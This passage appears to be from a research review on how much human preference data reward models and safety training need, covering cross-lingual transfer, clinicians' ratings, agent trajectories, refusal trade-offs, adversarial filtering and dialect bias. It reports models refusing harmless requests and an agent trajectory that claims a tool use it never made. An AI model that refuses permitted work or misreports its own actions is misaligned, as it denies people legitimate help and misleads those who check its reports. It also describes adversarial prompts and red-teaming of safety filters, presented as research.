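Transfer can also improve policies. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) used reward models from one language to train policies in another, without any preference data in the second language. The policies got better at summarization and conversation, including when human raters judged them. Hong and colleagues found that labels from an English reward model worked at least as well for DPO as labels from one trained in the target language, although an AI model judged the results.

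Most of the reward-model tests measure whether a model can recognize an English preference after translation. They don't show whether Korean or Thai speakers would have chosen the same answer. That depends partly on how groups of raters differ, and more English data cannot answer it.

### Law and medicine

There is less evidence from specialist fields. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) includes a test on preferences from a Reddit forum for legal advice. Training on the English versions raised accuracy on Korean translations from 58% to 60%, on Thai from 57% to 63% and on Chinese from 60% to 61%. The same approach produced a much larger gain on Chinese translations from a forum for simple explanations, from 51% to 68%. The preferences are based on the votes of Reddit users, who may be poor judges of whether legal advice is sound.

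Even comparisons by experts may not teach a reward model the standard that matters most in their field. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 26,804 comparisons of answers from 13 language models, made by more than 736 clinicians in at least 28 countries. The clinicians also rated individual answers for accuracy and harmlessness.

The clinicians' favorite model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings. Llama 3.3 70B failed in only 6.8%, but was the second least preferred of the 12 models in the main results. The models did not all answer the same questions, so these figures don't show which models are safer. Within the comparisons, though, features such as length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than their own ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did.

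The failures also varied greatly by specialty. Clinicians found serious problems in 89.9% of answers about electrocardiograms, which required the model to read an image, and in 38.2% of answers about pathology, but in almost none about general surgery or endocrinology. Medicine is therefore more than one domain for this purpose, and a reward model could do well on average across medical questions but still be unreliable in a specialty with few examples.

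Elhassan and colleagues studied the evaluation of language models and did not train a reward model. Their results suggest that a developer moving into medicine should collect separate ratings of safety and accuracy, but the results do not show how many medical comparisons a good general reward model would save.

Reward models sometimes carry over to unfamiliar material that requires specialist knowledge. *OpenReward* (2025) describes one trained on only 27,000 examples of long, knowledge-heavy answers. It beat similar models on tests from outside its training data, but it could also look up evidence before judging, which may have helped as much as any preference it had learned. *MedGUIDE* (2025) used expert scores for 500 exam-style medical questions to train a model that rated another 15,500. That model rated the quality of the questions, so its ratings provide little evidence about which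 medical answers people prefer.

### From chat to long agent tasks

Agents are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. Judging an agent means judging its trajectory, which is the full record of its messages, its actions and the results. An agent may book the wrong flight and still end with a polite message, so preferences about chat replies may not be enough to judge agents.

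*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called Plan-RewardBench. Each item contains two trajectories for the same task, and the judge must pick the better one. The tasks cover refusing unsafe requests, coping without a suitable tool, planning, and recovering from errors. Trajectories average about 11 turns, and the longest has 64. The worse trajectory often contains one subtle flaw, such as claiming to have used a tool without doing so.

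The researchers tested conventional reward models, reward models that write out their reasoning, and general language models acting as judges. All three struggled, and accuracy fell sharply on long trajectories. AI judges supplied the original labels, although people checked a sample. Two human annotators agreed well on that sample, so the task is not too subjective for people to judge consistently.

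Transfer between agent tasks looks better than transfer from chat. *AgentRM* (2025) fine-tuned a reward model on a single agent task and used it to choose the best of five attempts at other tasks. The reward model improved results on most of those tasks, whereas fine-tuning the policy on one task made it much worse at others. A reward model trained on the behavior of an 8-billion-parameter agent also raised the performance of a 70-billion-parameter agent by 12.6 points.

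How a developer asks for a judgement can also matter. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) found that models could recognize useful actions they had overlooked when doing the task themselves, if they saw the whole trajectory and had to say whether each action helped achieve the goal. Using these judgements as a training signal improved agents in a text-based household simulation and a simulated online shop. The researchers did not test software engineering or assistant work, which involve longer trajectories. A judge that has to approve actions as they happen also can't see how the task will end.

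Some agent skills need no preference data. In one training stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), a language model practised using tools on tasks drawn from a collection of 10,000. A program checked whether each attempt had succeeded, with no human or AI judge. The model improved by 7.8 points on one separate test of tool use and by 9.8 points on another, which involved retail customer service. Its scores in mathematics, science and coding held steady or rose slightly.

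A program cannot check whether an agent should have asked the customer before cancelling an order, so some agent tasks would still need comparisons. None of these experiments measured how many trajectory comparisons a reward model trained on chat would need, or how that number changes as tasks get longer.

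## How much feedback it takes to reduce harmful outputs

Researchers disagree about whether harmlessness is one general disposition or many separate cases. If it is one disposition, a model that learns to refuse help with a burglary should also refuse to help forge a prescription, and a few dozen examples might be enough. The superficial alignment hypothesis suggests this, since it implies that the model learned what harm is in pretraining. If the cases are separate, each kind of harm needs its own labels, because examples about burglary will not stop the model from recommending a home remedy that is dangerous for people with kidney disease.

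Published figures range from 80 examples to more than 160,000. Most of these experiments used demonstrations, often written by another model, and few used comparisons. Some researchers wanted better answers on average, while others wanted almost no failures.

### OpenAI's 80 demonstrations

The smallest figure comes from a study at OpenAI by Solaiman and Dennison (2021), *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, which aimed to improve GPT-3's answers to sensitive questions. They chose eight categories and wrote down how the model should respond in each. On health, for example, it should not diagnose illnesses or prescribe treatment.

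The researchers then put together 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer them in 40 to 340 words each. Seventy of the questions covered broad topics such as history, science and government policy. The other ten, such as what makes a person beautiful, came from categories in which the model had done badly.

Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on these demonstrations. They also fine-tuned control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, to check whether good writing alone would have the same effect. For the test, each model answered five new questions per category three times, and three people rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position. These are the average ratings for the largest model:

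| Category | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behavior | 2.55 | 4.35 | +1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | +1.36 |
| Political opinion and destabilization | 2.38 | 3.58 | +1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | +1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | +1.08 |
| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 | +1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | +0.42 |
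| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | +0.21 |

Much of the improvement came from generalization, since 34 of the 40 test questions had nothing similar in the training data. Good writing explains only part of the improvement, because the control models scored between the original models and the ones trained on the 80 demonstrations on an automatic measure of toxicity. Scores in arithmetic, trivia and language mostly stayed within one percentage point of the original. These results support the view that harmlessness is largely a single disposition.

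The uneven gains support the other view. Health started almost as high as terrorism but improved by 1.36, so a high starting score does not explain the small improvement on terrorism. Differences in how much the demonstrations covered each category are a more likely reason. Of the five targeted demonstrations printed in the paper, two are about beauty and likeability, which belong to the category that improved most, and none is about terrorism or sexual activity, which improved least.

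Average ratings can also hide serious mistakes. One test question came from a child whose teacher was abusing them. The fine-tuned model recognized the abuse and suggested telling someone, but it also told the child to be grateful for having a choice. The fine-tuned models also showed some new biases.

Solaiman and Dennison chose the initial number of examples by measuring the basic quality of answers rather than harm. They trained the largest model on increasing numbers of examples and checked its punctuation, whether it answered the question, and whether its answers were the right length. These mostly stopped improving at around 60 examples, so they started with 70 to be safe and added the ten targeted ones after a round of testing, for a total of 80. They suggest larger models should need fewer examples, because the same 80 had more effect on them. But they did not measure how harm changed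 with the number of examples for any model size.

### From a hundred examples to 100,000

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three small models on 20,000 general instructions and varied the number of added safety demonstrations from 100 to 2,000. An OpenAI model wrote the safe answers, most of which were refusals, and the researchers reviewed them.

Without safety demonstrations, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 100 demonstrations reduced harm, and adding 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. Scores on general tests barely changed. Two automatic systems measured the harm, and no test involved people deliberately trying to get around the safety training.

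Meta tested much larger amounts of data for *Llama 2*. It used about 900,000 helpfulness samples in every training run and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety samples. As the amount of safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. Meta describes the samples as data for RLHF, but it trained these six versions with its supervised fine-tuning procedure, so the experiment does not measure the effect of adding comparisons. Meta also scored the answers with its own reward models, which may have missed the same harms as the training data.

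In one of Meta's examples, a user asked for jokes for a comedy roast. With 10% of the safety data, or about 10,000 samples, the model still wrote insults. With 25%, it objected and then offered milder jokes, and with 50% or more it refused to write any. The safety score rose from 0.18 with 10% of the data to 0.91 with 25%, then barely changed. Over the same increase, the helpfulness score fell from 0.66 to 0.48, and it fell further to 0.38 with all the data.

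Meta's experience also somewhat supports the disposition view. The model learned to explain safety concerns so quickly that Meta stopped collecting safety demonstrations after a few thousand and moved to comparisons. Its answers were often more detailed than the ones annotators wrote. Meta also observed that models needed fewer safety examples if their pretraining data had been filtered less. This makes sense if safety training mainly teaches a model to use what it learned about harm in pretraining.

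More recent work on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, has used around 1,000 examples. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) wanted to restore safety in models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, an open model. They wrote a policy for each of eight kinds of harm and had DeepSeek-R1 apply them to harmful requests. Each of the 1,000 training examples contains a request, the reasoning about the policy and a final answer.

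| Starting model | Safe responses before | Safe responses after | Reasoning score before | Reasoning score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3 | 55.2 |

Across five models, safety improved by an average of 40 points on four tests, and reasoning fell by an average of 1.1 points. The 1,000 examples were heavily selected. The researchers gathered about 530,000 harmful requests, removed duplicates to leave 40,961, and generated an answer to each. GPT-4o gave perfect marks to only 2,368 of these, and the researchers chose a balanced set of 1,000 from them. No one had to label the answers, although people had written some of the original requests.

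These results show that a small set of examples can make a model much safer, but failure rates remain high. The 8-billion-parameter model gave unsafe responses to about 13% of the prompts in one of the four tests. None of these experiments shows how many more examples it would take to reduce the rate to 1% or 0.01%.

### From one kind of harm to another

If harmlessness is one disposition, training a model to avoid one kind of harm should help it avoid others. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested this in *When Do Model Internals Help?* by using DPO to train three open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on pairs of safer and less safe answers about cybercrime, physical harm or toxicity. They then tested the models on all three kinds of harm and on a general mix of harms. Training on one kind also made the models safer in general, which is further evidence that harmlessness is one disposition.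 The researchers did not calculate how many comparisons this saved.

They also varied the number of pairs, starting with 100, on the smallest model. DPO kept improving as the training set grew, both with the original data and with a version filtered for clearer contrasts, though the filtered pairs worked better. With small filtered sets, a method that directly changes the model's activations sometimes matched or beat DPO, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

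Safety learned through DPO may not survive further fine-tuning. The researchers tested the models with two kinds of adversarial prompts. DPO reduced the average success rate of the first kind from 41.1% to 2.7%, but fine-tuning the models on ordinary, harmless instructions raised it to 43.6%. The rate for the second kind fell from 28.8% to 1.7%, then rose to 14.9%. The models without DPO also became less safe after this fine-tuning, and they remained less safe than the DPO models. Developers who keep updating a model may therefore have to repeat its safety training, although they can reuse some of the old labels.

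Safety training can also fail to carry over when only the wording changes. Bianchi and colleagues safety-trained some models on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, and others on the same requests phrased as instructions. The models trained on questions were more likely to obey harmful instructions than those trained on instructions. Even before safety training, the model usually said no when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it would write an argument for the claim when instructed to.

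Meta also found that the models it tested were generally more likely to give unsafe answers in longer conversations than in response to single prompts. Llama 2 broke the rules more often when giving medical, financial or legal advice than in Meta's other two categories, crime and hateful or harmful activities, sometimes because it left out a disclaimer. A model can refuse many criminal requests for the same reason, but safe advice depends on the subject and the person asking. Labels for criminal requests are therefore likely to help more with other criminal requests than with medical advice.

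### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything is perfectly safe by some measures, so researchers also have to count false refusals, or refusals of harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues tested their models on 50 safe questions that resembled unsafe ones, such as where to shoot a photo. The model trained on 2,000 safety demonstrations responded badly to more than half of them. In this experiment, 500 to 1,000 examples already worked well, and adding more made the model less useful.

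Llama 2 also refused more harmless requests as Meta added safety data. With all the safety data, it still refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests, but it refused a much larger share of 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for the recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. In the tests by Guan and colleagues, DPO raised the average false refusal rate on a similar set of prompts from 20.5% to 27.7%.

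Even a low rate of refusing harmless requests can affect many people because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and safety training reduces the share of harmful requests that the model answers from 50% to 5%. Out of a million requests, the training prevents 450 harmful answers. If it also makes the model refuse another 0.05% of harmless requests, the model wrongly turns away about 500 more people. If it makes the model refuse another 1%, the number is almost 10,000.

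Bianchi and colleagues suspect that their training data contained too few safe requests that looked unsafe. Meta added such examples for its next generation of models, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes them as prompts that closely resemble adversarial ones but call for a helpful answer. If every kind of harm needs examples of both what to refuse and what to allow, counting only the refusals underestimates the data needed.

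Developers can also reduce false refusals by changing how safety answers are written, without collecting more examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared safety examples whose answers contained a refusal, an explanation of the problem, or both. Models trained only on explanations refused fewer harmless requests than the others with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 examples. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) replaced increasing shares of ordinary safety answers with answers that began with reasoning about whether the request was harmful. As that share grew, a Llama 2 model refused fewer harmless requests, with no loss of safety.

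### Removing one harm almost completely

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried to make one narrow harm extremely rare. They had a language model add one sentence to short excerpts from stories. They wanted to prevent any continuation that introduced an injury, defined as anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. They chose this harm because people without special training could recognize it.

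The researchers trained a filter to reject injurious sentences instead of retraining the model that wrote them. The filter was a small language model with 304 million parameters. They trained it on 166,210 continuations that people had labelled as injurious, not injurious or unsure, and treated "unsure" as injurious.

These labels differ from comparisons, which show only which of two outputs is less harmful. Both outputs may be unacceptable, or neither. A Bradley-Terry reward model has the same limitation because it learns only differences between scores. To block every unacceptable output, a developer also needs some labels that show what level of harm is unacceptable.

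About 2.4% of the story model's continuations contained an injury before filtering. After filtering, the estimated rate was between 2 and 5 in 100,000, depending on the version of the filter. With the best version, about 1 in 45,000 continuations contained an injury, roughly 1,100 times fewer than before.

Much of this improvement came from the filter's strictness. It rejected any continuation to which it assigned at least about a 0.2% chance of an injury, so it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. This did little damage because the story model could write another sentence, up to 100 times. Raters liked the filtered continuations almost exactly as much as unfiltered ones. A chatbot can also try again if it writes a bad answer to a reasonable question, but if a filter rejects the question itself, the user gets no answer.

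The researchers also had people search for injuries that the filter missed, and added 18,910 examples from these searches, including machine-written variations, to the training data for later versions. To keep the comparison fair, they removed the same number of ordinary examples. The new examples made the filter harder to fool. The average time people needed to find another mistake rose from 13 to 26 minutes with a special tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The filter did not measurably improve on ordinary stories, where the first version had missed only 2 of 2,447 injuries and the final version also missed 2.

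Ziegler and colleagues did not try smaller training sets, so their experiment doesn't show that 166,210 labels were necessary. A larger filter or one trained on newer data might need far fewer labels. Their dataset is about 2,000 times the size of OpenAI's 80 demonstrations, but they also wanted far higher reliability and used a much smaller model.

Filters can also help general assistants. Guan and colleagues trained small probes on a model's activations to detect and block harmful responses. The probes reduced the average success rate of adversarial prompts from 50.0% to 4.2% on a 14-billion-parameter model that had lost much of its safety through harmless fine-tuning, and they only slightly increased false refusals. A developer who needs very low failure rates may therefore get more from their labels by training both a policy and a filter than by training only a policy.

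### Showing that failures are rare

Reducing harm and proving that it is rare require different labels. Suppose a model fails on a proportion p of its outputs and a tester labels n randomly chosen outputs. If failures are independent, the chance of finding none is:

P(no failures) = (1 − p)^n

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs enough outputs that this chance would be at most 5% if the rate were p. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

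n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, n is 29,956. If a developer has to test 20 harms separately, the total is about 600,000.

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean outputs needed for one harm | For 20 harms tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 600,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 60 million |

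To show that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs 30,000 outputs if none of them fail, or about 47,000 if one does. A model that meets this limit can still fail the test by chance. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, there is only a 22% chance that 30,000 outputs will contain no failures.

If a tester checks 20 harms with 95% confidence for each, the chance of wrongly approving at least one can be much higher than 5%. Using 99.75% confidence for each harm keeps the overall chance at 5% or less, but it takes about 60,000 clean outputs per harm and raises the total to 1.2 million.

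OpenAI's test of its 80 demonstrations was far too small for this purpose. It had 15 answers per category from the largest model. Even if all 15 had been safe, the true failure rate could have been as high as 18%.

A proper test can require many labels. Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood had people label 100,033 ordinary continuations. Their final filter would have accepted about 74,000 of these, including 2 with injuries. Two failures in 74,000 put the true failure rate below about 8.5 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, only just under 1 in 10,000. Even with this many labels, they could not tell which version of their filter was best, because the best and worst versions differed by a single missed injury.

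Mistakes by labellers also matter more when failures are rare. In Redwood's test set, two people disagreed on 391 of the 100,033 labels, or 0.39%, and a third person settled these cases. This disagreement rate is more than 100 times the final filter's failure rate. If each output had received only one label, labellers' errors could easily have outnumbered real failures. Checking 600,000 outputs twice would take at least 1.2 million judgements.

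The researchers collected labels for about 390,000 different continuations across the whole project. They used more than half of these to choose settings and test the filters, not to train them.

Testing only on requests that could lead to a harm can save many labels. Suppose one request in 100 could lead to a certain harm. If the model fails on fewer than 1 in 100 of those requests, its overall failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Showing this takes 300 clean outputs from those requests instead of 30,000 from all requests. But the developer has to know which requests carry the risk, and the result is wrong if the model also fails on requests that looked safe. Testers can also check one set of outputs for several harms if the same requests could lead to all of them.

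AI judges could do much of this testing, as they did the harm labelling for Constitutional AI. But if a judge never detects one kind of harm, the measured failure rate for that harm will be zero, no matter how many outputs the judge checks.

Rare failures are also hard to collect for training. If a model fails once in 10,000 outputs, a developer who labels random outputs has to check about 10 million to find 1,000 failures. People who deliberately search for failures find them much faster. At Redwood's rate of one every 26 minutes, finding 1,000 would take about 430 hours, although these failures may differ from those that occur in normal use. This search also gets slower as models improve. Meta's testers found about one violation every 33 minutes in an early 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, but only one every 2 hours and 13 minutes after several rounds of testing and retraining.

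### How the need grows

For testing, a simple formula shows how the need grows:

number of clean outputs ≈ 3 × H × C / p

H is the number of harms that need separate tests, C is the number of contexts in which each could appear, and p is the limit on the failure rate. Contexts include different languages, single questions and long conversations. With 20 harms, five contexts and a limit of 1 in 100, a developer needs 30,000 clean outputs. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 multiplies that by 100, to 3 million, so the required reliability can affect the number of labels needed more than the number of harms does.

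There is no comparable formula for training data. The number of examples needed probably grows more slowly than the number of harms, because learning to avoid one kind of harm often helps with others. This transfer should work best for requests that a model can simply refuse, and less well for harms that depend on expert knowledge or the user's circumstances. New contexts may need their own examples even when the harm is the same, as the difference between questions and instructions shows.

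It is least clear how much more data higher reliability requires. Several hundred to a thousand demonstrations can prevent most of the obvious failures in a capable model. The experiments with general assistants stopped when failures were still common, and Redwood reached a very low rate only for one harm, using a filter. These results don't show whether going from 1 failure in 20 to 1 in 10,000 takes ten times as much training data or a thousand times as much.

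Guan and colleagues come closest to measuring the growth directly. They varied the number of pairs in one experiment and the kind of harm in another, but did not combine the two to find how many pairs each additional harm requires. A direct test would resemble the one still missing for the broad-task view, but with kinds of harm instead of kinds of request. It would also have to hold the rate of false refusals constant, because otherwise a model could pass by refusing more requests. With a limit of 1 harmful output in 10,000 for each of 20 harms, testing one model would take 600,000 labelled outputs, which may be why researchers have usually settled for much smaller tests.

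## Social bias and disagreement among raters

Most raters agree that a chatbot should not help with a burglary, so new labels on such requests tend to match the old ones. Labels are less dependable when raters share a prejudice or want different things. In those cases, a larger dataset may only capture the prejudice, or the majority's preference, more precisely.

### Errors that more labels cannot correct

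Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. If 10,000 randomly chosen people each give one label, the measured share will almost always fall within about one percentage point of the truth:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0096

If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, a million labels would reduce the margin of error on that split to a tenth of a percentage point. But a model that learns from those labels to always give answer A would still give 40% of people the answer they like less.

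Standard RLHF comes close to doing this. The 60–40 split puts A's score about 0.41 points above B's. If training with a KL penalty fully succeeds, it multiplies the starting odds of A over B by e^(0.41/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, and the policy gives A 98% of the time. With β at 1, it would give A 60% of the time. How often the policy gives the minority's preferred answer therefore depends on β, which the raters don't set.

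Labels can also come from the wrong people. If the public splits 60–40 but a developer's contractors split 70–30, every estimate from the contractors will be about 10 points off:

| Source of labels | Random error | Systematic error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 contractors | 4.6 points | 10 points | 11.0 points |
| 10,000 contractors | 0.5 points | 10 points | 10.0 points |
| 100 members of the public | 4.9 points | 0 | 4.9 points |

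The total error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. Using a hundred times as many contractors barely reduces it, but using a small sample of the right people cuts it by more than half.

Statisticians call a systematic error of this kind bias, whereas social bias is the unfair treatment or portrayal of a group of people. A survey with no statistical bias will accurately record a prejudice that most of the public holds. If a developer instructs raters to disregard a stereotype, their labels will differ systematically from public opinion, but the resulting model may treat people more fairly.

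Systematic errors are a reason to improve labels before buying more of them. A policy trained on many labels that share an error learns that error consistently, such as sounding certain because raters reward certainty, whereas a policy trained on too few good labels mostly keeps its behavior from pretraining. For social bias, keeping that behavior isn't safe either, because it includes the stereotypes in the training text.

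### Early tests on InstructGPT and PALMS

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful language, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxic text.

OpenAI tested social bias with pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as a person's gender. If the model gives one sentence a share p of the pair's total probability, the measure is:

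entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

An even split has an entropy of 1 bit and counts as unbiased, while a 90–10 split has 0.47 bits. InstructGPT was no closer to an even split than GPT-3, and telling it to be respectful moved it further away. It seemed to have become more certain of its choices, whether or not they matched a stereotype. A model that picks the stereotype 90% of the time gets the same score as one that avoids it 90% of the time, so the score doesn't show whether a model favors stereotypes.

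The 80 demonstrations in OpenAI's PALMS experiment had a more visible effect on how GPT-3 described people. Solaiman and Dennison had each model complete phrases about people of different genders, religions and races, 800 times per phrase, and looked for the most common descriptive words. For Black people, the original models produced words such as "thug", while the fine-tuned ones produced "All American" or "political". For Jewish people, the words changed from references to genocide and a derogatory term to "intelligence", which is also a stereotype. The fine-tuned models described women as "independent", but also as "tomboy". Some of the smaller fine-tuned models still associated Muslims with terrorism.

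These are impressions from the top words. Solaiman and Dennison did not measure how often a stereotype appeared. They wrote their target answers from a US perspective, and they say that no single entity should determine what behavior is appropriate everywhere.

### Prejudice about dialect

A model can avoid insulting a group by name and still think less of people who write the way many of its members do. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested this with tweets in African American English and versions of them in standard American English. They asked 12 models to describe the writer and compared the probabilities of words such as "lazy" or "intelligent":

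association = average of log( P(word | African American English) / P(word | standard English) )

A score of 0.18 means the word is about 20% more likely after the African American English text. Race never appeared in these prompts. In a separate test, the models described African Americans by name.

To examine human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5, which did. They used ratings of how favorable each model's top five adjectives were, from −2 to 2:

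| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans mentioned by name | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The first change was statistically significant and the second was not. Human feedback had trained the model to describe African Americans favourably when the prompt named them, with no clear effect on how it evaluated the dialect. Raters can easily see a racist statement in an answer and mark it down, but they are unlikely to notice a prejudice that appears only when someone compares the model's responses to two versions of the same text.

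The prejudice also affected hypothetical decisions. Given only a defendant's statement, the models favored conviction in 68.7% of cases when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. These models are now old, and GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may have differed in other ways besides human feedback.

*Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result in a more controlled test, which trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons with three different methods. None of the methods significantly changed which traits the model associated with African American English, although its associations with racial groups mentioned by name shifted more easily. Training for three passes instead of one, or on two other preference datasets, did not change the overall pattern. Meta's tuned versions of Llama, which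 had been through far more post-training, showed different biases. Barnhart and colleagues suspect that current methods can change a model's biases substantially only by introducing new ones, much as the PALMS demonstrations did.

They also translated Anthropic's comparisons into African American English and trained on those, with little improvement. This is not very surprising, because a comparison between two answers in the same dialect shows which answer is better, but not whether speakers of different dialects deserve the same judgement.

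Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, still found prejudice against African American English when they had ten open-weight models judge writers as possible tenants, neighbors and roommates. On average, negative adjectives were about 17% more likely after African American English than after standard English, and positive ones were about 11% less likely. All ten models were more negative about African American English when judging roommates, and nine were when judging neighbors.

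Results for Nigerian Pidgin were less clear. Negative adjectives became about 13% more likely, but so did many positive ones, and in the roommate test "loud" and "quiet" rose almost equally. Some of that change probably occurred because the models handle the language poorly. The effects were small overall, only modestly larger than those from swapping trivial facts, such as whether a person likes red or blue. Abdullah and Orji did not compare models trained with and without human feedback.

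In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three post-trained models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap in ratings between the dialects was larger when a model saw both tweets together than when it rated them separately. Labelling the dialects widened the gap, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found more favorable views when race was explicit. AI judges often produce preference labels by comparing two answers side by side. If the same effect occurs there, AI feedback could add dialect bias to a dataset, and rating each answer separately would partly avoid it.

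### Bias inside reward models

Social bias can persist even in a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs, the size of the Skywork training set. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters by changing only the race or gender mentioned in a prompt and leaving the response the same. It gave systematically higher scores when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man.

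That gap may not affect the policy directly. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, compares outputs for the same prompt, so a bonus that all of them receive cancels out. But the reward model also preferred responses tailored to the version of the person in the prompt, so training rewards the policy for answering the two groups differently.

According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), leading reward models tend to prefer text that contradicts stereotypes about race and religion, but text that confirms stereotypes about gender and professions. These opposite tendencies cancel out in average scores, so a model can look neutral overall. Results also depend on the dataset. Of five models studied in detail, the one that looked least biased on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another.

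Some of the problem comes from missing data, and more labels could help with that part. Research cited in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found reward models to be about 4% less accurate on African American English texts. The same paper reports that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets. At those proportions, a preference dataset of 100,000 comparisons would include between 7 and 180 in the dialect. Deliberately collecting a few thousand would help far more than doubling the whole dataset.

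### What agreement rates reveal

Raters who share the same taste but pick the better answer only 84% of the time would agree with one another about 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's raters did. The same rate would result if nobody made mistakes but 84% of raters always preferred one answer and 16% the other. Collecting more labels would average out mistakes, but it would only confirm a real difference in taste. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs several people to judge the same pair and the same people to judge similar pairs repeatedly. Most preference datasets have one label per pair and no record of who gave it.

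Raters can agree with one another and still be unrepresentative. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's raters, partly for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. A second set of raters, hired without that screening, agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened raters did (77% of the time) and also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. But both sets came from the same vendors, and the raters who labeled the training data were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia.

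### Asking a wider range of people

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records who gave each judgement. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and include samples matched to the US and UK censuses by age, gender and ethnicity. Each person filled in a survey about their background and values, then had up to six conversations with chatbots, some about values or controversial topics. In the first turn of each conversation, they rated replies from up to four of 21 models. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations.

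People from different places ranked the models differently. One model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. The differences persisted when people asked the models the same thing, such as whether God exists.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. Larger groups generally made better choices for the population. When only men chose, the result tended to be worse for the US sample as a whole. When 100 white people chose instead of a representative group of 100, the average result for the whole population improved, but the result for non-white people got worse.

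Even the most popular model was often not people's first choice. When US participants saw it alongside three others, they picked it at most 45% of the time, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random. The experiment only included models that existed in 2023, so a newly trained model might please more people.

Recruiting a wider range of raters doesn't help if the answers they choose from all reflect similar values. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among replies written to express different values, such as religious or secular comfort for someone who is grieving. Their preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then collected replies to the same prompts from 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models'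 replies leaned toward secular values and self-expression, which covered only 41% of people's preferences.

Ordinary sampling therefore gives raters few chances to express the other preferences. Only 15% of sets of four replies included at least one with traditional values. When the researchers asked a single model to write four replies that "represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%. With 10,000 sets, that is 6,000 chances instead of 1,500 to learn about a preference for traditional replies.

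Zhang and colleagues used four methods to steer models toward each of four kinds of values. Models fine-tuned on deliberately varied replies from one model beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time, while those fine-tuned on ordinary replies, even from 21 models, won about as often as chance. GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, so the experiment shows that models could learn the preferences from the varied replies, but not that people would have liked the resulting models.

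The researchers used this approach to collect Community Alignment, which has more comparisons than PRISM or Anthropic's HH-RLHF and far more information about disagreement:

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
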